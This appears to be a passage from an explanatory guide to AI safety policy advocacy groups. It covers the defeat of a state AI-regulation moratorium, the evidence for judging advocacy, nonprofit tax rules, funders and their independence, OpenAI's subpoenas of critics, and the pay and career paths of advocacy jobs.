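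Opposition from state officials can't by itself explain Monday's reversal, because Blackburn made her deal after the governors had spoken out. But it helps explain why Cruz had so few votes to spare. The officials also had their own reasons to act. The Texas state senator Angela Paxton told Woolf that Texas had just passed a law to protect children, and that its legislature would not meet again for two years.

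The fourth explanation is the hardest to judge. Many of the moratorium's supporters had not expected it to get so far, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. But by the last weekend it had survived the Senate's rules, and senior officials backed it. The campaign may also have been part of the reason for Trump's silence, since Davis told AP, in *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, that he had texted the president to urge neutrality.

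### How much credit can one group take?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if nobody had explained the problem with the deal's wording, there was a 40% chance that Blackburn would have kept the deal, and a 60% chance that the moratorium would have survived if she did. Together, the groups that found and publicised the problem would have reduced the moratorium's chance of passing by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

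A group that only helped to spread the analysis might account for two or three of those points, since others would have spread it anyway. LawAI might account for more, because few organisations could have analysed new legal text overnight. ARI and Encode had spent weeks building the coalitions that spread the analysis, so they probably had a larger effect than a group that only signed a letter. The evidence supports the view that safety groups helped to defeat the moratorium and that LawAI's analysis was probably important, but it doesn't show that any one group was decisive.

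The win was also smaller than some groups imply. ARI describes stopping a ten-year ban, but the last version under consideration would have lasted five years, and states could presumably have kept their laws by giving up the grants.

The moratorium's defeat was also not clearly a win for AI safety. Transformer called it a victory for groups opposed to the technology industry, and bet that a moratorium only on laws about extreme risks would have passed. Mowshowitz found that hardly anyone involved had mentioned catastrophic risk. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". The victory is therefore weak evidence that the same groups could pass an audit law, since many of these allies might not campaign for one.

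The win has only partly lasted. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that the coalition held together when Republicans tried again in December 2025. But that month Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatened states' broadband money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which was on the losing side, takes credit in *Defining the Future of Business* for persuading the administration to consider states' AI rules when it awards federal funds. Still, the vote left states free to pass the frontier AI laws that the FRONTIER Act would now largely override.

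### What public ratings of advocacy groups measure

Few people have tried to rate AI advocacy groups in public. The most detailed attempts come from Michael Dickens, a researcher and donor who publishes his reasoning. His report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, completed in September 2025, identified 77 organisations but ranked types of project, not groups. Two of its top four ideas were talking to policymakers about existential risk and drafting legislation on it. The other two concerned AI and animals.

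Dickens favoured advocacy mainly because it gets so little money and staff. By one estimate in the report, based on LinkedIn profiles, there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates. This shortage makes advocacy a promising field, but it doesn't show which groups are good at it. Dickens spent only three months on the report and had no background in policy. He acknowledged that some people he respects think advocacy usually backfires, and that he does not understand why.

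His donation reviews do compare groups. In 2024 he looked at 28 of them, mostly using public information. His top candidates were the AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, MIRI and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. In late 2025 he again favoured PauseAI US among groups that can receive tax-deductible gifts, and planned to give it $40,000. Among groups that can't, he tentatively favoured ControlAI.

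These rankings depend heavily on Dickens's own goals. He wants a global ban on superintelligence until it is safe, and prefers groups that put existential risk first and say so openly. He also looked for groups where extra money would help most, so he passed over the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which seemed to have enough. A job applicant can learn little about the quality of a group's work from its need for money, and that need can be a warning. The Center for AI Policy, one of his favourites in 2024, later ran out of money.

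Readers also objected that some policy groups can't discuss their best work publicly, so a review of public information will underrate them. Dickens chose not to send his notes to the groups before publishing, partly to save time, and MIRI had to correct his statement that it did not target policymakers. A commenter whose own group was also on the list argued that donations to PauseAI US did harm. This criticism could be a useful warning or an example of the harsh judgement that Teles and Schmitt expect from competitors.

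Dickens also estimated the cost-effectiveness of campaigns to send messages to politicians in 2025 and found that they look valuable. Such estimates usually multiply a very small chance of changing a decision by the enormous value of preventing a catastrophe, so a tenfold error in that chance produces a tenfold error in the result. The experiments on contacting legislators mostly concern less contested bills.

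Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, recommends ARI's sister charity in *Center for Responsible Innovation*. It praises the charity's experienced leaders and its work with both parties. It lists letters to Congress, advice to policymakers, a proposal and an event as early successes, but doesn't estimate what any of them changed. Founders Pledge also helps fund the charity, so its opinion is informed but not independent.

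### A checklist of evidence, strongest first

1. **A fair comparison.** The group contacted some legislators and not others, chosen at random or nearly so, and the first set acted differently. This is rare, but it is the best protection against luck.
2. **Documents that show the group's work in the decision.** A bill contains wording that the group proposed, and earlier versions did not.
3. **An account from a decision-maker or an opponent.** An opponent who admits that a group beat them has little reason to flatter it. A legislator's thanks at a public event are worth much less.
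4. **A prediction that came true.** The group said in writing what it expected to change, and by when.
5. **Independent reporting that considers other causes.** The best reports interview people on both sides.
6. **Praise from partners and funders.** They often know the work well, but may share the group's interest in looking successful.
7. **The group's own account.** This is most believable when it names other contributors and admits what failed.
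8. **Counts of activities.** Meetings, signatures and views show effort and reach.

The same record should include failures, so a newcomer can ask the group about every major campaign from the past three years, including those it abandoned, and what it learned from each. A group that reports no failures is either hiding them or choosing easy campaigns. Losing a difficult campaign doesn't reflect badly on a group, but losing several in the same way suggests that it isn't adapting.

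Any harm a group causes is part of the difference it made, even if the group meant well. Examples include stronger opposition, damaged relations with allies, and a concession that makes later laws harder to pass. Critics and former partners are more likely than the group to mention such harm. Their claims need the same test as the group's own, since a bill that failed after a protest may have been failing already.

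Outsiders should judge a weak law by what it changes, which may be far less than its sponsors first wanted. They can check a year later whether companies changed their practices, officials enforced the law and legislators strengthened it. Dickens looked briefly at history and found examples in both directions, but they suggested that weak rules lead to stronger ones more often than not. A group that counts on this should be able to name the next amendment it wants and the legislator who will propose it.

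## Who funds the groups, and how independent are they?

A few donors pay for most AI safety work, including much of the advocacy. Several of them became rich through technology companies, and some own shares in the AI companies that the groups want governments to regulate. Public records show a good deal about this money but often omit donors' names.

### What each kind of group may do

American groups mostly choose between two legal forms named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and a 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that pays no tax on its income but can't offer donors a tax deduction.

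| Legal form | Tax relief for donors | Lobbying for a bill | Support for a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charity, 501(c)(3) | Yes | Limited | Forbidden |
| US advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Allowed, if it isn't the main activity |
| British charity | Yes | Allowed if it serves the charity's purpose, but not as its only purpose | Forbidden |
| British nonprofit company | No | Unlimited | Allowed, within election spending rules |

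For an American charity, lobbying means trying to influence particular legislation. Its staff can explain the dangers of AI to legislators without this counting as lobbying, as long as they don't take a side on a bill. Charities can choose to have their lobbying limited by a formula based on their annual spending. Under this formula, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that amount going to urging the public to contact legislators. The limit never exceeds $1 million.

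Many organisations therefore run one of each. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for example, is a 501(c)(4) with a sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. Many foundations, and many employers that match their staff's donations, can't give to a 501(c)(4), so it depends more on rich individuals who don't mind losing the tax deduction.

### How to read a tax return and a lobbying report

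Most sizeable American nonprofits file a yearly tax return called Form 990. It shows income, spending, savings and the pay of senior staff. Schedule C covers lobbying and election work. Schedule L requires groups to report loans, grants and business deals with insiders and their families, according to ProPublica, which has a free database of returns.

According to Lucido Data's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*, ARI received $5.2 million in 2024, up from about $500,000 in 2023, and its assets rose from $0.5 million to $3.5 million. If its debts hardly changed, it must have spent roughly $2.2 million, which is the $5.2 million it received minus the $3.0 million increase in its assets. At that rate, its assets at the end of the year would have paid for about 19 more months.

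The public copy of a nonprofit's tax return hides donors' names, but a donor that is itself a nonprofit has to list its grants on its own return. Impala, another data company, lists $16.8 million for ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the largest AI safety funder, but gives no dates. If that figure is right, most of the money must have come after 2024, because ARI received only $5.7 million from all sources in 2023 and 2024. Either way, ARI appears to depend heavily on one donor.

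Readers should check the original return before relying on summaries like these. Lucido Data gives ARI's spending as zero in both years, and Cause IQ describes it as having no full-time employees. The returns are also out of date, because a group can file as late as November of the following year.

Quarterly federal lobbying reports list the amount spent, the bills and subjects discussed, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. The AI Policy Network reported $130,000 across four filings, an average of $32,500 each, which would pay for very few experienced lobbyists. The reports don't show which side the lobbyists took or which legislators they met. They also leave out protests, public campaigns and state lobbying.

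Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and top officials for paying clients, so a group's own staff don't appear in it. But ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the biggest donors to AI safety, using public information and some guesswork.

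| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical research, training and policy work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Projects that it recommends to wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
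| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Projects against extinction risk, including advocacy |

Some of these estimates are rough. The bulletin's 2026 figure for Longview, for example, comes from doubling the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. The largest grants it names went to research. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, received $160 million, and Redwood Research and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, were each due to receive about $70 million over two or three years. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

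The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. It has supported Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy. The fund is probably the most important institutional funder of groups that want strict controls, but it expects to provide less than 2% of the 2026 funding in the bulletin.

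The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and gives grants. It can afford to do both because of a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It has funded Encode, among other groups.

These donors also pay for some of the journalism about the groups. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, whose publisher also takes money from the Future of Life Institute. Transformer discloses this funding in its articles, and has reported criticism of AI companies and of Coefficient Giving.

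### The coming money from Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reports that other employees have promised shares that could be worth billions, and that the company will match them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, so the founders' pledges are probably worth well over $100 billion on paper, even if new shares have diluted their stakes.

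Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Advocacy groups may see little of this money soon, because new billionaires often give modestly at first and much of the money may go to causes such as malaria.

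The money could also shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance above 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash might hit several funders at once, and even a group with four donors may be less secure than it looks.

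### Do donors with ties to AI companies soften the groups' demands?

ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published plan to criticising Open Philanthropy. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Some of the groups' funders have close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in the company early on. Tallinn accepts that his investment is open to criticism but argues that well-known AI founders would have raised the money anyway, and that the profits pay for safety work.

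Coefficient Giving replies that it turns down the vast majority of proposals, for many reasons, so one can't infer its motive from a refusal. Its staff have also published examples of employees and grantees criticising AI companies, though they had to remove two journalists from these examples because Coefficient Giving had never funded their publication.

ARI's record is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that money from Open Philanthropy's advocacy arm made it adopt Anthropic's position. In September 2026, ARI signed the Senate letter defending state laws that Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden.

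But ARI doesn't ask for a pause, and the groups that do have received little from Coefficient Giving. A funder doesn't need to tell groups what to say if it can choose ones that already agree with it. Coefficient Giving's staff may sincerely think that a pause is unrealistic or that protest does harm, but the effect on which demands get money would be the same. The evidence fits this kind of selection better than direct pressure, although pressure would rarely leave a public record.

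Donations from Anthropic's staff will make the problem harder. A commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that these donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Some organisations have prepared for this. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. A written policy is most useful if it also covers shares, because an employee's donation may be worth more when Anthropic does well.

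### Are the groups fronts for billionaires or companies?

Allies of the AI industry make almost the opposite complaint, that the groups want too much regulation because their backers would profit from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Others describe the whole field as a project of a few billionaires.

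The critics are right that the money is concentrated. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, written before the recent growth, reports that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The foundation had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. One couple's preferences can therefore affect which party hears about AI risk from people it trusts.

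The claim about profit is weaker, because the strictest duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act start at revenue levels that Anthropic exceeds and most start-ups don't. Large companies can still afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a rival that has just crossed a threshold, so advocates should take the objection seriously when they draft a bill.

Encode publicly criticised Anthropic's bill, which the groups should have supported if they were fronts for the company. PauseAI wants to stop Anthropic's main business, so funding it would make little sense for anyone hoping to make money from AI. The industry's own campaign also relies on billionaires, including the backers of the super PAC Leading the Future.

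### OpenAI's subpoenas

During its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, including Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether Musk was involved.

Some of the demands went much further. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a subpoena that covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was working on SB 53 at the time.

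Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had good reason to ask who backed Encode, because Encode had joined the case on Musk's side. That is a fair reason to ask about funding, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill. It also doesn't apply to The Midas Project, which had not joined the case. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them. OpenAI had more reason to question the Future of Life Institute, since Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

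Encode's lawyers objected to the subpoena, and Calvin said OpenAI never followed up. SB 53 became law, and Encode has since grown from three full-time staff to ten. But The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said insurers refused to cover the group after the subpoena. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct.

The subpoenas don't seem to have silenced the best-known targets, and the publicity may have helped them. A smaller group without free legal help might have kept quiet, and nobody would know. Besides campaign funding, groups that criticise rich companies need money for lawyers and insurance, which many grants don't cover.

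### Do funders prefer research to advocacy?

Dickens's report for Rethink Priorities contains a quick estimate that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that direct advocacy alone receives 1–15% of funding, with a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million a year out of $800 million.

These numbers are uncertain because funders often don't publish political grants. The numbers also exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, since technical researchers need expensive computing power and advocates mostly need salaries. But computing costs don't explain the three-to-one ratio of researchers to advocates within AI governance.

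Funders have some good reasons to prefer research. A bad research grant usually just wastes money, whereas a bad lobbyist can turn one party against the subject or help to pass a flawed law that lasts for decades. Outsiders also find it hard to judge confidential work in Congress. And tax law makes it much easier for a foundation to fund a research charity than a 501(c)(4).

Other reasons are weaker. The former employee found that the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and people tend to trust work they know how to judge. Dickens accepts that advocacy can backfire but argues that somebody has to take that risk eventually, because no safety law will pass without advocacy. The case for waiting also depends on having time, so a ten-year research programme is a poor investment for a donor who expects AI to automate its own development by 2028.

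### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides during two years of campaigning for its licensing proposal and smaller measures. They also ran eight briefings that reached over 150 people. Congressional offices accepted their edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. A former employee still concluded that nobody really knows how much the work achieved.

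The centre ran out of money in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it several times, but the other large funders did not step in. People who knew those funders blamed the centre's mistakes. It had hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two members of the founding team left after disagreements about direction. The former employee came to accept more of this explanation while writing about the closure, but still thought that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups.

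Whatever the cause, the demand for licensing AI developers lost its main advocate in Washington. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a full legislative plan of this kind. ARI and Encode, which ask for less, found larger backers. The FRONTIER Act contains no licensing system for developers. Congress might well have rejected one anyway, but with the centre gone, fewer people were left to argue for it.

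Funding doesn't decide everything, since ControlAI and MIRI ask for stricter measures than the centre did and are still operating. One or two committed donors can sustain advocacy for a strict demand. That advocacy is then vulnerable to mistakes by the few groups they support, because other funders are unlikely to rescue a group whose demand they never shared.

### PauseAI's October deadline

In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would last only until October. In August, Coefficient Giving committed nearly 600 times what PauseAI had spent since 2023.

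The shortage had already affected PauseAI UK. PauseAI's central body could fund the group only until the end of June. In its own appeal, the group reported having enough money for about three months at its lowest level of spending, and asked for enough to cover salaries and basic costs.

In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote on 25 November that grassroots groups were "very underfunded" in both charitable and advocacy money and needed more within weeks. Gates also argues that lack of money makes groups too cautious to use the opportunities they get. Gates founded a grassroots group and wrote the appeal with organisations that would benefit from it, so it is not a neutral assessment.

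It is unclear whether PauseAI has secured enough money for 2027. Its local chapters mostly support themselves, and many could continue with volunteers if the central body had to cut staff. But they would find it much harder to train new organisers or run a campaign in 12 countries at once, and PauseAI was counting on both for its growth.

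## What jobs are there, whom do they suit and where do they lead?

Advocacy groups hire mainly for government affairs, law, policy research, communications and organising. Salaries in recent American advertisements range from about $65,000 for a volunteer manager to $230,000 for an experienced lawyer. Few of the advertised jobs require technical knowledge of AI, but most call for experience of similar work, so the field is hard to enter straight from university.

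### What people in each job do

Government affairs staff spend much of their time getting meetings with lawmakers and following up on them. On a typical day in Washington, according to ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), the adviser emails dozens of congressional staff in the morning, helps a senior colleague give a briefing over lunch, visits offices in the afternoon and improves the briefing materials in the evening. The job suits someone who can hear "no" dozens of times and keep going. Applicants don't need a background in AI, but they must be willing to talk openly about extinction and be good at working with Republicans.

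Encode's *Director of Federal Affairs* is a more senior job. The director negotiates the wording of bills, looks for larger bills that could include Encode's proposals, such as the annual defence bill, and leads its opposition to federal preemption. Encode asks for at least three years in lobbying, senior congressional work or the executive branch, and offers extra pay to former chiefs of staff. It wants someone whom congressional staff already trust, while ControlAI will train newcomers if they are persuasive.

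Lawyers may work on bills, court cases or both. The *Legal Policy Counsel* at Americans for Responsible Innovation analyses bills as soon as they appear and watches the courts for cases that affect the group's agenda. The *Lawyer* (2026) at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology plans lawsuits, writes amicus briefs and requests government records. The first job requires strong contacts in Washington, while the second can be done from home anywhere in the country.

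Researchers at an advocacy group get less time to think than they would at a university. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Analyst* warns that the job may not suit people who want "prolonged periods of independent research". In one day, an analyst might brief congressional staff, draft a blog post and write a memo on whether the group should endorse a bill. People who would hate to put a paper aside because a committee has moved its vote would probably be happier at a research institute.

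The Future of Life Institute's *Communications Associate* (2026) spends about 30% of their time on each of three things: press work, social media and keeping the team's projects organised. The job suits a quick writer who doesn't mind following up with printers and updating calendars.

Organisers get people who are worried about AI to act. At Humans in Control, a nonpartisan grassroots group, the *Distributed Organizing Manager* recruits volunteers, gets them to take a first action and then a second, and coaches the keenest to lead others. The group wants someone who can win the trust of conservatives and rural churchgoers as well as Democrats. By contrast, a new group that planned to launch in late summer 2026 wants an *Organizing Director* with a "populist orientation" and ten years of experience. Its team comes from the climate movement, civil rights groups, unions and progressive election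 campaigns.

| Job | Employer | Experience | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal policy counsel | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Law degree and 4 years | $200,000–230,000 |
| Director of federal affairs | Encode | 3 to 10 years or more | $175,000–210,000 |
| Lawyer | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Law degree and 3 years | $150,000–180,000 |
| Organising director | New group, not named in the advertisement | 10 years | $150,000–175,000 |
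| Policy adviser | ControlAI | No minimum | $90,000–160,000 |
| Policy analyst | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Degree, with 2–3 years preferred | $80,000–100,000 |
| Communications associate | Future of Life Institute | 2 years | $75,000–115,000 |
| Distributed organising manager | Humans in Control | Staff-level campaign work | $65,000–80,000 |

Several of these vacancies have closed, but they show what groups pay. Starting salaries may be well below the top of the advertised range. ControlAI says most new advisers start in the lower half of its range, between $90,000 and $125,000. Leaders of groups can earn more than anyone in the table. *Executive Director*, a vacancy at a new left-of-centre group, offered $250,000 to $300,000.

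Pay outside the United States can be much lower. PauseAI's *Communications Director* (2025) offered €40,000 to €60,000 for a remote job. The top of that range was worth less than the Future of Life Institute's lowest salary for an associate.

### Is the field short of people?

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of people who work on extreme risks, surveyed people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Respondents could pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and advocacy was among the top choices, along with policy and governance. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. They may still consider it important, since the question was about where to add resources and technical research already gets most of the money.

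They disagreed widely about how great the danger is. The median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking in the field. The critic also complained that widely read memos had primed attendees to favour some priorities. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The complaint about priming was mainly about a different result, the support for more work on people using AI to seize power.

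The choice of attendees affected the score for advocacy, but it's hard to say in which direction. Another commenter thought the summit should include the strongest critics from PauseAI, MIRI and academic machine learning. More people from PauseAI and MIRI would probably have raised the score, while more academics might have lowered it.

AI policy advocacy probably has few openings. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that roughly 500 people work in AI safety governance. Its author runs a think tank and declares an interest. Only about a fifth of those people talk to decision-makers instead of doing research, which makes about 100 advocates. Even if groups expanded by half in a year, they would hire only about 50 people. They tend to advertise one or two posts at a time. In March 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute's *US Policy Team Member* (2026)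 offered two posts for people who would spend much of their time in Congress.

Far more people are preparing for this kind of work than there are advocacy jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of work on hiring published up to April 2026, counts 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy. Its author's best guess is that several hundred people finish them each year, many of whom will go into research or government instead. *Hiring Manager*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the institute's fellowships attract thousands or even tens of thousands of applications.

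Employers still struggle to hire because they want experience that most applicants lack. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found signs of high demand for experienced political operators, though its author stresses that there is little public data. A few of the fellowships left places empty despite receiving a very large number of applications. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager* also lists communications leads and policy advisers among the people the field needs most, and notes that they often have no clear way into it.

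So a former committee lawyer may get several offers while a bright graduate gets none. Needs also differ by type of group. Memos written for the summit broadly agreed that a lack of talent, not money, was holding the field back. That may be true of well-funded groups in Washington, but the grassroots groups in Gates's appeal wanted both volunteers and money to pay staff.

### Ways into the field

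Career capital means the skills, contacts, reputation and credentials a person gains from a job. 80,000 Hours thinks the best source of it for an advocate is a staff job in the executive branch, Congress or a state politician's office, followed by a job in public relations or communications. It suggests that people without relevant experience spend a year in such work first.

**Legislative staff work.** A congressional intern will mostly answer phones and won't specialise in AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*. But many staff jobs require only a bachelor's degree, and people can be promoted quickly. Staff learn how an office decides which meetings to accept and which bills to support, which advocacy groups need to know. State legislatures attract fewer applicants and act faster than Congress.

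**Election campaigns.** A campaign worker whose candidate wins may get a job in the new office. Members elected in November 2026 take office in January and have to hire staff, so this route offers unusually many openings now. There will then be far fewer until the 2028 campaigns begin. Campaign work also ties the worker to a party.

**Journalism.** One expert told 80,000 Hours that the field urgently needs people who know how to get media coverage. Reporters have that skill and can show it with published work, so they may need less retraining than anyone else on this list. But they have to get used to arguing for one side.

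**Law.** Lawyers earn the most, but it takes a long time to become one. An American law degree takes three years, and the two legal jobs above require another three or four years of practice. Someone who started in 2027 would qualify for them in 2033 or 2034. The median respondent to the February survey gave AI an even chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2033. Law is therefore a good route for people who are already lawyers, but doubtful for a beginner who expects rapid AI progress.

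**Advocacy on other issues.** Holly Elmore of PauseAI US used to be an animal welfare activist, according to Transformer. 80,000 Hours also recommends consumer protection and digital rights groups. A campaigner who has organised a coalition or won a change in the law can show an employer results. The new organising group wants this experience more than knowledge of AI.

**Fellowships** such as Horizon and TechCongress are hard to get into, but they place people in government offices and let them skip much of the usual hiring process. 80,000 Hours says advocacy has no established fellowship, so fellows usually learn about government or research first and move into advocacy later.

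**Volunteering.** PauseAI US has asked for local group leaders who can give 5 to 10 hours a week. Its April 2026 conference in Washington offered volunteers four days of training and practice in lobbying. Neither leads directly to a paid job, but both let people find out whether they like asking strangers for things before they leave their current job.

Some routes also require people to move. Emily Marais, discussing *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), wanted more opportunities that didn't require relocating for months. Organising and some legal jobs are often remote, but most government affairs jobs are in Washington because the meetings are there.

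### Is it easier to leave government than to enter it?

80,000 Hours says it is typically easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way round, and advises people to get government experience first to keep their options open. It gives no figures, so readers have to judge the claim on indirect evidence.

Job advertisements suggest that government experience helps people move into advocacy. Encode pays more for senior congressional experience, and Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers analysts who have worked in a legislature, the executive branch, a think tank or another advocacy group. Mark Beall's move from the Pentagon to the AI Policy Network also fits this pattern. This evidence doesn't show that people find it hard to return to government.

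One appointment in 2026 hints at the difficulty. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was going through the paperwork (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). This is weak evidence, because the department did not publicly blame Burns's past employers, which were companies rather than advocacy groups.

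Some evidence points the other way. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes people moving back and forth between government and outside research organisations throughout their careers. Past holders of GovAI's *Research Scholar* post have gone on secondment to governments. Dean Ball wrote publicly about AI policy before becoming a White House adviser, though his scepticism about regulation suited the administration that hired him. Leaving government has obstacles too. For example, senior Senate staff may not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year after they leave.

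80,000 Hours is probably right about people who have campaigned loudly or worked for one political side. Its advice matters less for an analyst at a bipartisan group whose work looks much like a think tank's. Starting in government also takes time, and someone who expects the main decisions within two years may not want to wait.

### What a job can close off

Almost every job in Congress is partisan, and people rarely switch parties. Political appointees in the executive branch nearly always belong to the president's party. Even a donation to a candidate can tie someone to a party. Two years at a left-of-centre organising group would make it hard to work for a Republican senator, whereas briefing Republicans for ControlAI for the same period might help. Career civil servants keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands, so party ties matter less for them.

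**Clearances and visas.** Many national security jobs require a security clearance, which can take more than a year. Investigators look at foreign ties and drug use, and current marijuana use will generally disqualify an applicant, even in states where it is legal. Applicants for clearances and for American visas are also asked about arrests. An arrest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but a Stop AI member arrested at a blockade will have to explain it for years.

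**Lobbying.** Federal law generally treats employees as lobbyists if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying over three months. Barack Obama's ethics rules barred registered lobbyists from political jobs at any agency they had lobbied in the previous two years, unless they got a waiver. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's version of these rules in January 2025, but a later president could bring them back. Applicants who hope to work in government should ask whether the job would require them to register as lobbyists.

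**Citizenship.** Most federal jobs are open only to American citizens. Some congressional offices can hire people with green cards, and many think tanks hire foreigners. Advocacy groups set their own policies, and ControlAI says in its job advertisement for Washington that it can't sponsor visas. Foreigners should check their eligibility before spending years building contacts in Washington, where few employers can hire them.

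### John Sherman's brief appointment

Public statements can also close off jobs. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, an award-winning journalist who hosted a podcast about AI risk. *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* said he would turn the subject into a "kitchen-table conversation" for Americans. The center soon parted ways with him. Transformer reported that he had previously called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

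People disagree about what Sherman meant. In *dirk's quick takes*, dirk says Sherman only predicted that the public would try to destroy the labs if it understood the danger, and accuses the center of giving in to a pressure campaign. Another complaint in the same discussion was that the center shouldn't have hired Sherman if it was going to dismiss him for those remarks.

The two versions are very different morally, but the difference may not have mattered much to an organisation that needs access to lawmakers. An opponent could quote either in a hearing, and the center would have to spend its time there explaining it. The center is also partly responsible, since it could have found a podcast host's remarks before announcing the appointment.

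Sherman was able to stay in the field, and in November 2025 he launched a new organisation to tell the public about extinction risk. In June 2026 the center gave the job of leading public engagement to Rochelle Nadhiri, a former communications executive at Meta and Robinhood (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

80,000 Hours advises people who want to influence legislation to keep a professional tone online, and warns that government employers will read their posts. It advises people drawn to grassroots work to seek a wider audience. Someone who hasn't decided between the two should probably keep the professional tone, since they can easily become more outspoken later but would find it almost impossible to withdraw a recording.

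### Burnout and short contracts

80,000 Hours says advocates need thick skin, since companies and politicians may try to intimidate them. Encode expects staff to work at least 40 hours a week, handle emergency requests and work some weekends. An exhausted advocate may not find a government job, such as congressional aide, any easier, because the hours are also long and turnover is high.

Benefits can look more generous than they are. Encode's job advertisement offers unlimited paid leave but mentions no minimum. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also offers unlimited leave, with a minimum of 15 days a year. The minimum is more useful than the unlimited allowance to someone in a small team who feels guilty about taking time off.

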